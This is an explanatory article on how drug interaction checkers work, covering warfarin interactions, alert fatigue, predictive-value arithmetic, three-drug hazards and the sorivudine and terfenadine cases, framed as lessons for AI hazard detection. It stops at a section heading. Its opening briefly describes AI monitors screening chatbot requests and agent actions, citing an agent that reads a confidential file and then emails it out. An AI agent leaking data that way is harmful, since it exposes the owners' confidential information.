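# Lessons from drug interaction checking for AI detection of combinatorial hazards

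## How a drug interaction checker works

A drug interaction checker is software that warns a prescriber or pharmacist when two medicines on a patient's list may be harmful together. In hospitals and clinics, it is usually part of the electronic health record. When a doctor selects a drug, the program checks it against the drugs the patient already takes and shows a warning if it is listed as interacting with any of them. The checker is a kind of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-related advice or warnings while they work. Federal incentive payments for using electronic records helped spread these checkers across the United States.

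A harmful drug interaction is one example of a combination hazard, a harm that two or more things cause together but none causes alone. Bleach and ammonia-based cleaner are a household example. Each is safe enough on its own, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. Developers now use AI systems for several versions of the job that drug checkers have done for decades. Language models check prescriptions. Automated monitors read chatbot requests for questions that seem harmless but add up to something dangerous, a problem that AI papers often call compositional risk. Other monitors, and sometimes people, review the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but sending an email after reading the file can leak its contents.

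### Two ways drugs interact

A drug-drug interaction is a change in one drug's effect caused by another drug taken with it. Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* that the effect can become too strong, which can injure the patient, or too weak, which leaves the illness untreated.

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes the level of another by altering how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or excretes it. A well-studied example involves warfarin, a pill that slows blood clotting. Each tablet contains two mirror-image forms of the same molecule, and the S form is five to six times as potent as the other, according to *Effect of ceritinib on the pharmacokinetics of coadministered CYP3A and 2C9 substrates*. The liver breaks down S-warfarin mainly with an enzyme called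 CYP2C9, which the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole inhibits. S-warfarin then leaves the blood more slowly and accumulates, and the patient's blood clots less readily than the prescriber intended. The antibiotic may also reduce clotting by killing gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs to form clots. The review *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (2023) presents both mechanisms as theory.

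Even a small change in a drug's level can matter. Warfarin has a narrow margin between too little and too much, so clinicians adjust the dose to a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), as *Rifampin-warfarin interaction in a mitral valve replacement patient* explains. In the ceritinib study, the cancer drug ceritinib, a weak inhibitor of CYP2C9, raised total exposure to S-warfarin by 54%, which the investigators considered enough to be clinically relevant.

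*Warfarin and Antibiotics* also reviews data on bleeding with the antibiotic. In one study of older people on long-term warfarin, those admitted with bleeding from the upper gut had nearly four times the odds of a trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole prescription in the previous 14 days (odds ratio 3.84). An infection might itself upset a patient's clotting, so a comparison with people who got amoxicillin or ampicillin, antibiotics with no observed significant interaction with warfarin, is more telling. The odds ratio in that comparison was 2.80. Two further studies in the review found a raised risk of admission for bleeding, one with an odds ratio of 2.70 and the other with a rate ratio of 5.08, though the latter's confidence interval ran from 2 to almost 13.

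In a pharmacodynamic interaction, two drugs act on the same bodily function and their effects add up or cancel out, but neither drug changes the other's level in the body. Perindopril, a blood pressure drug, and spironolactone, a diuretic, both make the body retain potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat. *Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital* (Očovská, Maříková and Vlček, 2023) describes a patient who took this pair and had a potassium level of 5.4 mmol/L, slightly above normal. Another patient took the pair plus amiloride, which also makes the body retain potassium, and had a life-threatening level of 9.0 mmol/L.

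Roughly 40% of interactions are pharmacokinetic, according to *Characteristics of CYP3A4-related potential drug-drug interactions in outpatients* (2024), but some pairs don't fit into a single category. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen impair platelets and damage the stomach lining, and they also increase sensitivity to warfarin, as *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* (2014) describes. A checker doesn't need this pharmacology when it runs, because someone has already worked it out and entered the pair in a table.

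### One order, step by step

Suppose a 74-year-old woman who has taken warfarin for years because of an irregular heartbeat gets a urinary infection. Her doctor opens her record and starts to order trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

The record system can call the checker when the doctor opens the record, selects a drug, or signs the order, according to *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, a guide for system builders from the standards body Health Level Seven (HL7). For a check at drug selection, HL7 recommends that the call include the patient's medications, and leaves medical conditions and other records optional. The US certification criterion for ordering software, *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE*, also bases the check on the patient's medication list, and requires the warning to appear before the order is complete.

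The checker depends on that list. If another clinic prescribes her warfarin and nobody enters it, the checker finds no pair and the order goes through without an alert. The list may also include a drug she stopped taking last year, or one she collects but never takes. HL7 names unknown adherence and poor data as limits on any checker, and leaves out herbal products, vitamins and food because record systems represent them less uniformly than medicines.

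Next the software must identify the ingredients in each product, because doctors order products and interaction tables mostly list ingredients. A sample order in HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) CDS IG* is for a 5 mg warfarin sodium tablet, with the code 855332 from RxNorm, a US catalogue of drug names. The software has to get from that code to "warfarin", and from the antibiotic's code to two ingredients. Losing one of them, sulfamethoxazole, would be a serious error here, since *Drug–Drug Interactions Between Oral Anticoagulants and Calcineurin Inhibitors in Nephrotic Syndrome* (2026) advises caution with that ingredient in particular, because of CYP2C9. Kontsioti and colleagues could not map every entry when they matched three interaction references to RxNorm and its international extension. Some entries, such as "insulins", were too general to match, and others had no counterpart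 in the catalogues, so the researchers dropped every pair that contained one. That is acceptable in a research project, but in a clinic a product without a match goes unchecked.

Even a correct match loses information. Treating two salts of the heart drug metoprolol as plain "metoprolol" is usually harmless, but an anti-inflammatory gel and tablet can also be grouped under one ingredient. HL7 cautions that a checker often needs to take route and formulation into account.

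The software then pairs each ingredient of the new order with each ingredient on the patient's list and looks up each pair in a knowledge base, a maintained table of interacting drugs, severities and advice. If the woman takes five single-ingredient drugs, her two-ingredient antibiotic requires ten look-ups. The three tables that Kontsioti's group compared each held between about 38,000 and 65,000 pairs, and they differed widely in which pairs they included. A pair absent from the table produces no warning, so on the screen it looks the same as a pair that experts have studied and found safe. A table of pairs also cannot list a higher-order interaction, which is an effect of three or more components that their pairs do not predict. As a partial remedy, some lists add a rule based on the number of drugs. For example, the list that Očovská and colleagues used has an entry for three or more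 drugs that act on the central nervous system.

A matching row supplies a severity grade and some advice. The *British National Formulary*, the standard British prescribing reference, calls an interaction severe if the result may threaten life or do permanent damage. It separately grades whether the evidence comes from formal studies, a few case reports, or theory. The severity grade describes how bad the outcome could be, but readers can easily mistake it for how likely the outcome is. The advice may be to avoid the combination, change the dose, or monitor the patient. For warfarin and this antibiotic, the sensible options are another antibiotic or an early INR test. Grading is harder when the right grade depends on dose or route. Kontsioti's group found pairs with several grades and kept the highest for their analysis. A live checker that did the same because it lacked the dose would give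 the mildest version of a combination the same grade as the worst.

The hospital's own settings then decide whether the match becomes a warning. HL7 reports that most US health systems buy their knowledge base from a commercial supplier, and that each institution can change the alert types and thresholds. The certification criterion requires severity levels to be adjustable, and requires vendors to limit who can adjust them to either identified users or system administrators. A round of deregulation has so far left this requirement in place. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the October rule from the federal office that runs the certification programme, does not list interaction checks among the criteria to be changed, and neither did ONC's earlier *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. A committee that raises the threshold to reduce unhelpful alerts may also turn off the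 warning for an important pair, and two hospitals that bought the same table can end up warning about different interactions.

Filters can also use facts about the patient to reduce the false alarms that plain look-up produces. A checker's sensitivity is the share of real hazards that it flags, its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, and its positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that point to a real hazard. HL7 describes look-up without patient context as high in sensitivity and low in positive predictive value. It cites a test on past records in which eight algorithms that used patient data showed the potential to cut interrupting alerts by more than half. But if the woman has no recent INR on file, the filter must follow a default that its designer chose. Warning anyway brings back the false alarms, while staying silent means that a missing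 laboratory result turns off a safety check.

Many systems use tiering, which means that they show the warnings that get through differently according to severity. A passive alert is only displayed, perhaps as a line beside the order. An interruptive alert must be answered before the user can continue. A hard stop is an alert that the user cannot override alone, and one randomised trial used it for this pair. HL7's design presents warnings as "cards", short messages with suggested actions attached, and its worked example of warfarin with an anti-inflammatory painkiller produces four of them. Timing matters as much as form. Warnings typically appear at the end of ordering, after the doctor has chosen the drug and perhaps told the patient, so HL7 wants them shown earlier. Software that checks at both selection and signing must keep track of the first warning, or the doctor may see it again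 within a minute.

Finally, the system records the doctor's response. She may cancel the order, switch antibiotics, or go ahead despite the alert, which is called an override. The override rate, the share of alerts that are overridden, is high. HL7 cites studies in which clinicians ignored about 90% of interaction alerts. One contributor is alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts because they receive so many, most of them unhelpful. AHRQ PSNet's *Overriding drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, a US government summary of a review of 34 studies, links alert fatigue to overrides. Some overrides are appropriate, meaning clinically justified. Reviewers would probably call this one appropriate if the doctor had good reason to prefer this antibiotic and booked an INR test for three days later. However, the log may contain only a click and a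 reason picked from a menu, with nothing about the blood test or whether the patient bled.

### Potential interactions and actual harm

The checker finds potential interactions, which are listed pairs of drugs given to the same patient, whether or not harm follows. An adverse drug event is actual harm to a patient from a medicine, and the number of these events differs enormously from the number of potential interactions.

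Očovská and colleagues counted potentially harmful drug combinations and the harms that matched them in 812 people aged 65 or over admitted to a Czech university hospital through its emergency department. They used a consensus list of interactions that experts consider important in older people, a much stricter standard than a general database. Even so, 375 patients (46%) had at least one listed combination. Only 35 patients, fewer than one in ten of those flagged and 4.3% of the whole group, had a harm or an abnormal laboratory result that matched the interaction. Low potassium was the most common predicted harm, with 240 listed combinations, but the investigators found only one abnormal laboratory value and no clinical event from it. This was partly because doctors had often prescribed a potassium-raising drug alongside the potassium-lowering one. In 70 cases, the list flagged a patient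 for both high and low potassium. Ten further patients had a clinically evident interaction that was not on the list.

Such counts depend on judgement, because warfarin can cause a bleed unaided and nobody can check whether the patient would have bled without the second drug. *The risk and cost of drug-drug interactions in an older population* (Hughes, Bennett and Cahir, 2025) used a statistical comparison instead. It covered 782 older people admitted to a Dublin hospital, and compared those admitted because of an adverse drug reaction with those admitted for other reasons. The study's list held 28,225 pairs graded severe, and 40.4% of the patients took at least one. After adjustment for differences between the groups, taking a severe pair made no detectable difference to the odds of a reaction-related admission (odds ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.28). The odds were higher for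 patients taking pairs that raise the risk of bleeding (odds ratio 1.83). The label "severe" alone was therefore almost useless for predicting this kind of harm, but a narrower group of pairs on the same list was informative.

The best general estimate is that drug interactions cause about one hospital admission in a hundred. A meta-analysis of 13 studies, reported in Pharmacy Magazine's *Interactions 'a significant cause' of hospitalisations*, attributed to interactions a median of 1.1% of admissions, and 22.2% of the admissions caused by adverse drug reactions. In *Emergency room admissions induced by drug-drug interactions in the elderly*, Letinier, Pujade and colleagues (2022) found a similar rate of 1.0% among 5,860 emergency admissions in Bordeaux. They judged that 36 were probably due to an interaction and 22 certainly were.

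The true figure may be higher. Letinier's group counted only combinations that the reference sources contraindicate or warn against. The Czech study used a broader list, counted every admission to which an interaction contributed, and found 3.3%. The share of admissions due to adverse drug reactions of all kinds also seems to have grown, at least in France. *Incidence and preventability of hospital admissions for adverse drug reactions in France* put it at 8.5% in 2018, up from 3.6% in the previous national study in 2007. If interactions still account for 22% of these admissions, as in the older meta-analysis, they would account for nearly 2% of all admissions, but this is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different countries and decades.

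## What counting and probability predict

If interactions cause only one or two in a hundred hospital admissions, a checker has to pick out a few real dangers from a very large number of harmless combinations. Some of this difficulty follows from arithmetic alone.

### Counting the combinations

A patient on 10 drugs has 45 possible drug pairs. Each drug can pair with nine others, but multiplying 10 by 9 counts every pair twice, so the total is 90/2. The same 10 drugs form 120 possible triples. In general, n drugs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

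A knowledge base has to cover every drug that any patient might take. With 2,000 ingredients, a round number for illustration, there are 1,999,000 pairs and about 1.33 billion triples. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each combination would need about 17 working years for the pairs and about 11,000 for the triples. Adding one more ingredient would create 2,000 more pairs and nearly two million more triples. Each of the three tables that Kontsioti's group compared would cover only 2% to 3% of the pairs in this example.

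Most of these combinations are rare in practice. *Co-Prescription Trends in a Large Cohort of Subjects Predict Substantial Drug-Drug Interactions* used a national health survey from 2009–2010 and found only 672 pairs that at least 0.1% of the US population took together. One editor could review that many carefully. But 0.1% of the US population is about 300,000 people, so a pair below this cut-off can still have many users.

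### Rules for whole classes

Editors can shorten the work with class rules, which cover many pairs at once. A typical rule is that any strong inhibitor of an enzyme interacts with any drug that depends on that enzyme for its removal. The FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes a table of labels that editors can use in such rules. A strong inhibitor raises total exposure to the enzyme's most sensitive test drugs at least fivefold, where total exposure is the area under a graph of the test drug's blood level over time. A moderate inhibitor raises it two- to fivefold, and a weak one 1.25- to twofold. A "sensitive substrate" of the enzyme is a drug whose total exposure rises at least fivefold when taken with a strong inhibitor.

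For CYP3A, a group of liver enzymes that breaks down many medicines, the table lists 20 strong inhibitors and 40 sensitive substrates. One rule covers about 800 pairs, and the editor has only 60 labels to maintain. If a company brings out another strong inhibitor, one new label produces 40 new warnings, all of them wrong if the label is wrong. Nobody may have tested any of those pairs in people.

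Rules also go wrong when they use doctors' drug classes, which group drugs by purpose or chemical family. Among the cholesterol-lowering statins, the FDA lists simvastatin and lovastatin as sensitive to CYP3A inhibition, classifies atorvastatin as less sensitive, and does not list rosuvastatin as a CYP3A drug. Among the macrolide antibiotics, clarithromycin is a strong CYP3A inhibitor and erythromycin a moderate one. A rule against "macrolides with statins" would treat clarithromycin with simvastatin, a strong inhibitor with a sensitive substrate, the same as erythromycin with rosuvastatin, which share no enzyme or transporter in the table.

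The fibrates, another family of drugs for blood fats, differ even more. *Inhibition of CYP2C8 by Acyl Glucuronides of Gemfibrozil and Clopidogrel* reports that gemfibrozil raised the concentration of the diabetes drug repaglinide 8.1-fold. *Lack of effect of bezafibrate and fenofibrate on the pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics* reports that total exposure to repaglinide with either of those fibrates was 99% of its level with placebo. A rule against taking any fibrate with repaglinide would correctly flag gemfibrozil but would also wrongly flag bezafibrate and fenofibrate.

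Some interaction rules hold for whole drug classes. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* (Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues, 2021) includes example interactions chosen to show editors the problems they would meet. In one, monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a group of older antidepressants, interact with indirect sympathomimetics, which are stimulants and decongestants that release the body's own adrenaline-like chemicals. This interaction applies to every drug in both classes. In another, tyrosine kinase inhibitors, which treat cancer, interact with proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, but this matters only for the cancer drugs whose absorption depends on acidity. The class names don't indicate this difference, so someone has to know the mechanism.

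Enzyme labels are better than family names, but they are still averages. The FDA labels the heart drug diltiazem a moderate CYP3A inhibitor, but notes that it raised exposure to some sensitive drugs, such as the anxiety drug buspirone, more than fivefold. The table also leaves out pharmacodynamic interactions, so a checker needs a separate rule to catch two drugs that both raise potassium.

### Why most alerts can be false

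Suppose a checker examines 100,000 drug pairs on patients' lists and 500 of them are real hazards, a prevalence of 0.5%. If the checker's sensitivity is 90%, it flags 450 of the 500. If its specificity is also 90%, it flags 10% of the 99,500 harmless pairs, which is 9,950 false alerts. Only 450 of its 10,400 alerts point to a real hazard, so the positive predictive value is about 4%.

The general formula is:

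positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

Raising the specificity to 99% cuts the false alerts to 995 and lifts the predictive value to 31%. Specificity would have to reach about 99.5% for half the alerts to be right. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because a checker that caught all 500 hazards at 90% specificity would still have a predictive value below 5%. A clinician who ignores most of these alerts may be acting sensibly, even if the checker looks accurate on paper.

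These inputs are invented, but the results are plausible. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

A designer can also raise the prevalence of real hazards among the cases the checker examines by limiting it to a higher-risk group. Suppose a drug pair is dangerous mainly for people with poor kidney function, and 5% of the cases in that group are real hazards. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the predictive value is 32%, about the same as from cutting the false-alert rate tenfold. This is the statistical case for the patient filters that HL7 describes, although the checker will not flag hazards outside the chosen group.

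False alerts also become more likely as a patient's drug list grows. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs. A patient on 10 drugs with no real interaction has 45 pairs, so the chance that none of them triggers an alert is 0.99^45, or about 64%, and the chance of at least one false alert is about 36%. That chance is about 10% for a patient on five drugs and 85% for a patient on 20. To keep it down to 5% for the patient on 10 drugs, the checker could wrongly flag only about one harmless pair in 900.

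The 36% chance of a false alert applies when software checks the whole list, for instance when a patient is admitted to hospital. When a doctor adds a tenth drug to nine already checked, only nine pairs are new, and the chance of a false alert is about 9%. Checking the 120 triples as well, with the same 1% error rate, would raise the chance for the whole list from 36% to 81%.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which class rules make unlikely. If a checker wrongly treats a drug as a strong inhibitor, it may raise a false alert for every sensitive drug the patient takes. False alerts are then concentrated in fewer patients, who each get several. The average stays at 0.45 false alerts per 10-drug list, but the share of patients with at least one could be from 1% to 45%, depending on how the errors cluster.

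### How pairs can miss triples

Even a perfect table of pairs can miss a dangerous triple. How much of a drug builds up depends on how fast the body removes it: if removal slows to a fifth of its normal rate, total exposure rises fivefold. Many drugs leave the body by several pathways, such as two different liver enzymes, and an inhibitor may slow only one of them. Pharmacologists estimate the result by adding up what remains of each pathway:

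exposure ratio = 1 ÷ [f₁/(1 + I₁/K₁) + f₂/(1 + I₂/K₂) + …]

The exposure ratio is total exposure with the inhibitors divided by total exposure without them. Each f is the fraction of the drug that normally leaves by one pathway, and the fractions add up to 1. I is the concentration of the inhibitor that acts on that pathway. K, the inhibition constant, is the inhibitor concentration at which the pathway runs at half its normal rate. If nothing inhibits a pathway, I is zero and the pathway runs at its normal rate. *A Review of CYP-Mediated Drug Interactions* gives the version for a single inhibited pathway, known as the Rowland–Matin equation. Scotcher, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use a version for any number of pathways and inhibitors in *Addressing a Common Misconception of Simple Additive and Cumulative Drug Inhibition*.

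Suppose a main enzyme clears 90% of a drug and a minor enzyme clears the other 10%. The patient might also take an inhibitor of one enzyme or inhibitors of both. Each inhibitor has an I/K of 9, which slows its enzyme to a tenth of the normal rate.

| Enzyme inhibited | Removal rate left | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Main only | 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 | 5.3-fold |
| Minor only | 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91 | 1.1-fold |
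| Both | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 | 10-fold |

A table of pairs would probably carry a strong warning about the main-enzyme inhibitor and nothing about the other, because a 1.1-fold rise is too small to matter. If the doctor follows the warning and cuts the dose to 19% of normal, exposure returns to the intended level. If a colleague later adds the minor-enzyme inhibitor, exposure rises to 1.9 times that level without any alert. The problem is even harder when two enzymes clear a drug equally, because either inhibitor alone raises exposure only 1.8-fold, but the two together raise it tenfold.

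The pairs hold enough information to predict these results if the table stores numbers and pathways. In the first example, the main-enzyme inhibitor cuts the drug's removal rate by 81% and the minor-enzyme inhibitor cuts it by 9%. Together they cut it by 90%, which leaves a tenth. A checker could add those percentages, but not if the table only grades one pair "severe" and has no entry for the other.

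Counting the interacting drugs is a poor substitute, because inhibitors of the same enzyme add much less. A second, equally strong inhibitor of the main enzyme would raise exposure from 5.3-fold to only 6.8-fold. Scotcher and colleagues call it a common misconception that several weak inhibitors of one enzyme are likely to add up to a strong interaction. Even for a drug that depends wholly on one enzyme, doubling exposure takes four inhibitors that would each raise it 1.25-fold alone. If each added inhibitor is half as strong as the one before, the total inhibition never exceeds twice that of the strongest. Their analysis covers only competitive inhibitors, which compete with the drug for the enzyme, not those that permanently disable it.

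Repaglinide is an example of a large three-drug effect. *Inhibition of CYP2C8 by Acyl Glucuronides of Gemfibrozil and Clopidogrel* reports that repaglinide's concentration rose 8.1-fold with gemfibrozil alone and 19.4-fold when the antifungal itraconazole, a CYP3A inhibitor, was added. The figure for gemfibrozil alone seems solid, since *A Phenotyping Tool for Seven Cytochrome P450 Enzymes and Two Transporters* found a similar 7.5-fold rise in exposure. But this is not a clean test of the formula, because the FDA also lists gemfibrozil as an inhibitor of OATP1B1, a transporter that carries repaglinide into the liver, so the effect may involve more than the two enzymes.

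Whether a triple counts as a higher-order interaction depends on what one expects from its pairs. *Minimal biophysical model of combined antibiotic action* sets out the explicit rule that antibiotic researchers use. In this rule, A is the growth rate of bacteria under drug A, as a share of normal, and AB is the rate under drugs A and B together. If only single-drug and pair effects matter, growth under all three drugs should be A×BC + B×AC + C×AB − 2×A×B×C. For example, if each drug alone leaves 80% of normal growth and each pair leaves 60%, the three together should leave about 42%. A measured value of 10% would indicate a higher-order interaction.

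Laboratory results conflict on how much this matters. *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli* found that interactions became more frequent with more drugs, and concluded that higher-order effects are too common to ignore. But Katzir, Cokol and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions*, describe a "dose model" that accurately predicts the effects of three and four drugs from measurements of pairs at a few doses. If that approach works generally, the number of experiments grows with the number of pairs, which is far smaller than the number of all combinations. However, bacterial growth is much easier to measure than harm to patients. Patient data on several drugs at once are so scarce that researchers commonly piece together analyses of pairs, as *Mining and visualizing high-order directional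 drug interaction effects using the FAERS database* explains.

### Three drugs and the kidney

One suspected three-drug hazard does have large studies in patients. The "triple whammy," as doctors call it, combines a diuretic, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker (two similar kinds of blood pressure drug). Doctors fear that it causes acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

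The kidney filters blood under pressure, and each of the three drugs can lower that pressure. The diuretic reduces the volume of blood, and the painkiller narrows the vessel that leads into the filter. The body can compensate by tightening the vessel that leads out, but the ACE inhibitor or angiotensin blocker prevents this. In theory, the kidney could keep working on two of the drugs but fail on all three.

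*Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers* (Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues, BMJ, 2013) tested this. The researchers used British general practice records to follow 487,372 users of blood pressure drugs for an average of 5.9 years, excluding people who already had kidney disease. Hospital records showed 2,215 first admissions for acute kidney injury. The researchers matched each case with up to 10 people of the same age and sex who had been followed for as long, and compared the drugs the two groups were taking. To isolate the effect of the painkiller, they compared people who took it with people on the same kinds of blood pressure drug without it.

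| Painkiller added to | Rate ratio for kidney injury (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Diuretic | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.28) |
| ACE inhibitor or angiotensin blocker | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.15) |
| Diuretic plus ACE inhibitor or angiotensin blocker | 1.31 (1.12 to 1.53) |

This is the pattern the theory predicts. The extra risk with all three drugs was greatest in the first 30 days (rate ratio 1.82) and had disappeared after 90 days (1.01). The absolute risk was small. The whole group had seven admissions per 10,000 people per year, and a 31% increase would add about two admissions, though people who need all three drugs probably start from a higher risk.

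The study is less convincing on the safety of the pairs. The confidence interval for the diuretic pair runs up to 1.28 and the interval for the triple starts at 1.12, so the two risks could be similar. In an accompanying editorial, *Safety of coprescribing NSAIDs with multiple antihypertensive agents*, Nitsch and Tomlinson made a similar point and concluded that "the jury is still out" on the pairs. They added that the records missed painkillers bought without a prescription, and patients whose doctors noticed the problem and stopped the drugs before hospital care became necessary.

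Researchers have since revisited the question in two Japanese studies of insurance claims. In *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025) confirmed that adding the painkiller to the other two drugs is risky. Kidney injury was about twice as frequent in patients who added it as in patients who took only the other two (rate ratio 2.08). People often take painkillers because they are ill, and illness can itself harm the kidneys, so the team also compared patients with themselves at earlier times. After the team adjusted for surgery and for other drugs linked to kidney injury, such as antibiotics, the odds ratio was 1.44. They did not test whether the painkiller is just as dangerous with a diuretic alone.

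The second study, *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026), compared each patient's rate of kidney injury on different combinations of the drugs, in 92,880 patients who had had at least one such injury. It found no sign that the third drug adds to the risk, since the rate on all three drugs was almost identical to the rate on just the diuretic and painkiller (rate ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.19). The researchers concluded that this pair is the main cause of the danger.

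Comparing patients with themselves removes lasting differences between people, but not changes in a patient's health. Diuretics alone were associated with a 9.9-fold higher rate of injury. The researchers acknowledge that doctors often start or increase diuretics when a patient is getting worse, and that such a large background risk could hide a modest effect of the ACE inhibitor or angiotensin blocker. When they counted only the period up to each patient's first injury, the rate on all three drugs was 0.41 times the rate on the diuretic and painkiller alone. Adding a blood pressure drug is unlikely to protect the kidneys that well, so differences in the patients' condition probably explain part of the result.

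If the 2026 study is right, a checker could catch the danger with a single entry for diuretics with anti-inflammatory painkillers. But that entry would also warn many people whose risk is barely raised if the 2013 study is right, and a better rule would warn only patients who also take the third drug.

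## How case reports and safety databases reveal dangerous pairs

The triple whammy studies tested a danger that doctors already suspected. Somebody has to suspect a pair of drugs before researchers run such a study or an editor adds it to a knowledge base. The suspicion may come from a doctor's report of a sick patient, laboratory tests on a new drug, or a statistical search through thousands of reports. In two well-known cases, it came only after patients had been seriously harmed.

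### Sorivudine and fluorouracil

In 1993, Japan approved sorivudine, an antiviral pill for shingles. Eighteen patients who took it died within 40 days of the approval. All of them were also taking a cancer drug that the body converts to fluorouracil. Patients who took sorivudine alone, or with other kinds of cancer drugs, had no symptoms of poisoning. Because chemotherapy weakens the immune system and makes shingles more likely, many of the people who needed sorivudine were at risk of dying from the combination.

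Fluorouracil kills dividing cells, including healthy ones in the gut and bone marrow. The enzyme DPD normally breaks fluorouracil down. Gut bacteria turn sorivudine into bromovinyluracil, which binds permanently to DPD and disables it, so fluorouracil builds up. Researchers later gave rats sorivudine with tegafur, one of the cancer drugs involved. All the rats died within 10 days, with the same bloody diarrhoea and falling blood counts as the patients.

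Nippon Shoji, which made sorivudine under the brand name Usevir, had some warning. Before the launch, it produced a staff manual which said that side effects could "lead to death in the worst cases", according to The Pharma Letter's *Nippon Shoji aware of Usevir effects*. The company had claimed that it did not regard the combination with fluorouracil as potentially fatal. Patients had also died during the clinical trials, and The Pharma Letter's *Nippon Shoji On 105-Day Suspension* reports that the health ministry suspended the company for failing to disclose those deaths. The company reportedly said that it had not considered sorivudine the direct cause. Interactions are easy to miss in this way because, when a cancer patient dies with the symptoms of fluorouracil poisoning, the obvious explanation is the chemotherapy rather than a shingles pill.

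Nippon Shoji and its partner Eisai learned of deaths on 20 September, but the public announcement came only on 12 October, according to The Pharma Letter's *Nippon Shoji and Eisai share probe*. Of 270 doctors who later answered a questionnaire, 88% knew about the interaction. Their largest source was newspapers (48.5%), and only 2.5% had learned of it from the package leaflet.

Brivudine, a related shingles drug sold in Europe, produces the same by-product and has the same interaction. The European Medicines Agency's *Conclusions scientifiques et motifs de la modification des termes* counts 52 reports of the interaction up to July 2019, 51 of them serious. Until mid-2011, the rate was about six reports per million brivudine patients. Doctors received a warning letter in late 2012, and no new cases began in the year from July 2013. A year later the rate was back to about five per million,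 and by 2017–18 it was nine. These rates are based on a handful of cases a year, so chance may explain some of the changes, but the agency was worried enough to add a patient alert card and a checklist for prescribers.

The reports prove that the interaction exists and the enzyme studies explain it, but neither can show how often the combination kills. The rates are calculated across all brivudine patients, most of whom were presumably not having chemotherapy, and nobody knows how many people took both drugs and survived without a report.

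A checker that looks only at current medicines would miss the danger of giving fluorouracil to a patient who finished brivudine last week. DPD takes 18 days to recover fully after a course of brivudine, and the agency requires a gap of at least four weeks before fluorouracil.

### Terfenadine and enzyme inhibitors

The FDA approved terfenadine (Seldane) in May 1985. It was the first antihistamine in the United States that caused no more sleepiness than a placebo in trials. The liver enzyme CYP3A4 converts almost all of each dose into fexofenadine, which relieves allergy symptoms. If a second drug inhibits the enzyme, unconverted terfenadine builds up and blocks potassium channels in the heart. The heart then takes longer to reset after each beat. This appears on a heart tracing as a longer QT interval, and it can lead to torsades de pointes, a fast and sometimes fatal abnormal rhythm.

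Doctors at a naval hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, recognised the first case in autumn 1989, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*. *Preventable Adverse Drug Reactions*, a course for medical trainees from the Center for Education and Research on Therapeutics, describes a case published in 1990. A 39-year-old woman had been taking terfenadine and an antibiotic for a week when she began taking ketoconazole, an antifungal. She soon started to faint. Her QTc, the QT interval corrected for heart rate, was 655 milliseconds; normal is below 440. It returned to normal after she stopped the drugs. Because she had started the ketoconazole on her own, there may have been no order for it that a checker could examine.

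The patient was taking four medicines, so her case alone could not prove which were responsible. A small experiment described in NEJM Clinician (1993) gave much stronger evidence. Investigators gave six healthy volunteers terfenadine for a week and then added ketoconazole. All six then had unconverted terfenadine in their blood and a longer QT interval, and four had to stop ketoconazole within a week because their heart tracings changed. Six people were enough because the rise in drug level is common, even though the dangerous rhythm is rare.

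The trials before approval were unlikely to detect that rhythm. According to the Center for Education and Research on Therapeutics, an average of 1,500 people take a new drug before it is approved. A harm that affects one user in 20,000 has about a 7% chance of appearing even once in a group that size. Interactions are even harder to find, because only people who also take the second drug are at risk. If 2% of the 1,500 took ketoconazole, the problem could appear in only 30 people.

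Warnings about terfenadine's interactions reduced the danger but did not remove it. The manufacturer sent letters to health professionals in 1990, 1992 and 1996, and the label carried a boxed warning from 1992. FDA's *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997) cites three studies which found that patients were still getting terfenadine with drugs they should never take with it. One showed that pharmacies' interaction software did not always prevent this. Patients also kept leftover pills for the next allergy season, when they might be taking an antibiotic from another doctor.

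The FDA tolerated this risk until there was a substitute. In July 1996 it approved fexofenadine, which gives essentially all of terfenadine's benefit without affecting the heart's potassium channels. Six months later, it proposed to withdraw terfenadine. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 1998 (FDA, *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine*, 1998), nine years after the first recognised case.

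### Mibefradil's growing list

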